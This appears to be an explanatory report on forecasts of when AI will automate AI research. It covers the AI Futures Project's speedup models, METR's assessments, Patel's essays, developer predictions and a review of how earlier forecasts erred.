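The superhuman AI researcher is a demanding milestone, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is close to the "superhuman research-scientist agent" in OpenAI's Critical tier. Anthropic could cross its own threshold earlier, because doubling the pace of progress would be enough.

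### Modeling automated research

Other forecasts describe how AI speeds up its own development. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, uses a simple model to predict when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model needs three numbers: how much AI speeds up coding today (u), the speedup that would correspond to an automated coder (U), and how long it takes for the speedup minus one to double (d). Subtracting one removes the work that engineers could do without AI. The time remaining is:

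T = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, chose medians of 2 for the starting speedup (u), 20 for the speedup to be reached (U) and 5 months for the doubling time (d). With these values, the part of the speedup due to AI would have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, from August 2026 to about May 2028.

The wait depends heavily on the estimate of today's speedup. Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value. With that value and the other two numbers unchanged, the wait would be about 44 months.

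The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's staff surveys showed the speedup rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The speedup minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters thought one unusually strong model had distorted the trend, and corrected the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to other researchers. A doubling time of three and a half months would shorten the wait from 21 months to about 15.

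The AI Futures Project's full model adds growth in computing power and human staff, and the effect of automation on how fast research proceeds. Its original version used time horizons to estimate the requirements for an automated coder. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a METR researcher objected that changing one parameter could move the forecast date from 2028 to 2049. The parameter describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and the researcher doubted that anyone could estimate it well.

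METR's simpler model predicted that 99% of AI research would be automated by around 2032. The AI Futures Project has since come to prefer basing its forecasts on coding speedup, with time horizons and company revenue as alternatives. The leading company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the capability index, which was recently growing by about 15 points a year. The revenue method uses this relationship, but forecasters then have to guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would earn.

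In August, Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs himself, and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have favored numbers that fit their existing views.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland and colleagues moved their predicted dates much earlier after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

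They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
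| Extending staff's estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speedup per index point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of AI improving itself, by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027, if the process takes off |
| The full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

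The last method discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because many of the discarded futures had faster growth. The remaining futures may also be misleading if the August model's error came from a basic flaw rather than an unlikely outcome. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

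Agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on data from Anthropic and the forecasters chose the methods after seeing METR's report. If overall acceleration were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's own contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, the same as the forecasters' figure for May.

Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said this would take at least most of a decade.

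Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 without showing much ability to invent new fields or ask deep questions. Patel thinks this ability matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models and don't need a new theory to explain them. Persistence and broad knowledge may be enough to find many such methods.

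He also cites signs that this is already happening. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

The analogy is weakest where checking a result takes a lot of computing power. Checking a formal proof takes little, but finding out whether a new training method works may require a large experiment. METR's doubts about research judgment apply here because a model that can't tell which experiments are promising will waste computing power. OpenAI's figures measure how much AI its researchers used, not how much faster they made discoveries.

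In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered a reader who said the essay didn't match what they saw at work. He agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. His forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most work, and on automated research then removing such weaknesses.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In this scenario, AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power, and each improvement helps them find the next.

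Forecasters who agree about today's models can still expect very different progress if they disagree about whether efficiency gains will speed up or slow down. Suppose AI research doubles the efficiency of a fixed supply of chips in six months. If each further doubling takes 20% less time than the last, ten doublings take about 27 months. If each takes 20% more time because the easy ideas run out, ten doublings take 13 years.

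Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that AI would then quickly overcome limitations such as needing far more data than people do. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he seems to mean automation of work in general, so the 13-year gap is larger than their disagreement about AI research. Their probabilities for a rapid feedback loop are a better comparison, and according to Patel, both men considered that difference fairly small.

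### What developers expect

Companies know about models that outsiders haven't seen, and they control the announcements. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (June 2025) reported that OpenAI expected its coming models to reach High in biology. Fortune (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting this of "some of the successors of our o3". OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High a month later.

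A few weeks before that, the lone Metaculus forecaster had chosen April 2026. OpenAI was right mainly because it was predicting its own decision, so its success doesn't show that it can predict when a model will really be able to help a novice.

Anthropic made a bolder prediction about ability in its March 2025 advice to the US government. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the advice, in which Anthropic expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027 that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology. The post's author was skeptical.

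It would be hard to place a model like that below CB-2. But in September 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas in biology, so models would have to improve a great deal within months for the prediction to come true in that field. The expectation Anthropic gave prospective investors in November is narrower, since a model could meet the company's AI research threshold without rivaling Nobel laureates.

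### How earlier forecasts erred

The best-known scenario for automated AI research is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes AI progressing from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that they had considered 2027 the most likely single year, but that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 more likely than any other year and still think the event will probably happen after it.

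*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier grades, because they combined many measures and the November comparison looks only at that speedup.

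| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best virology team after 2030 | It did so by April 2025 | Too late |
| 27% of novices with AI complete the laboratory tasks | 5.2% did | Too much uplift |
| *AI 2027*'s pace of progress through mid-2026 | About 70–90% of that pace | Too fast |
| A time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February | Probably too slow |
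| Less than a 4% chance that AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | Estimated at 1.7-fold | Probably too slow |

Older forecasts made a larger error about training methods. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, forecasts by Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that methods would become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, methods would become less than 4 times as efficient at 30% a year, but 243 times as efficient at 200%. Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper about a single task, according to the retrospective.

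Forecasters have also had trouble knowing how far to trust their models. Lifland's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he forecast 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. The AI Futures Project's dates have also changed repeatedly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

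Most of these errors about what AI can do were predictions of slower progress than occurred, but that is partly because such errors are discovered sooner. If someone predicted 2035 for an event that happened in 2026, the mistake is already clear, but if they predicted 2027 for an event that won't happen until 2035, nobody can know that yet. The record through 2026 may therefore overstate how cautious forecasters are.

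Some forecasts may never be fairly tested, because a deliberate slowdown would violate their assumptions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated that its dates assume companies will move as fast as technically possible. Anthropic's training delay is probably too short to matter much, but a long legal pause would make it hard to tell whether a tier forecast for 2027 was missed because the forecast was bad or because the policy succeeded.
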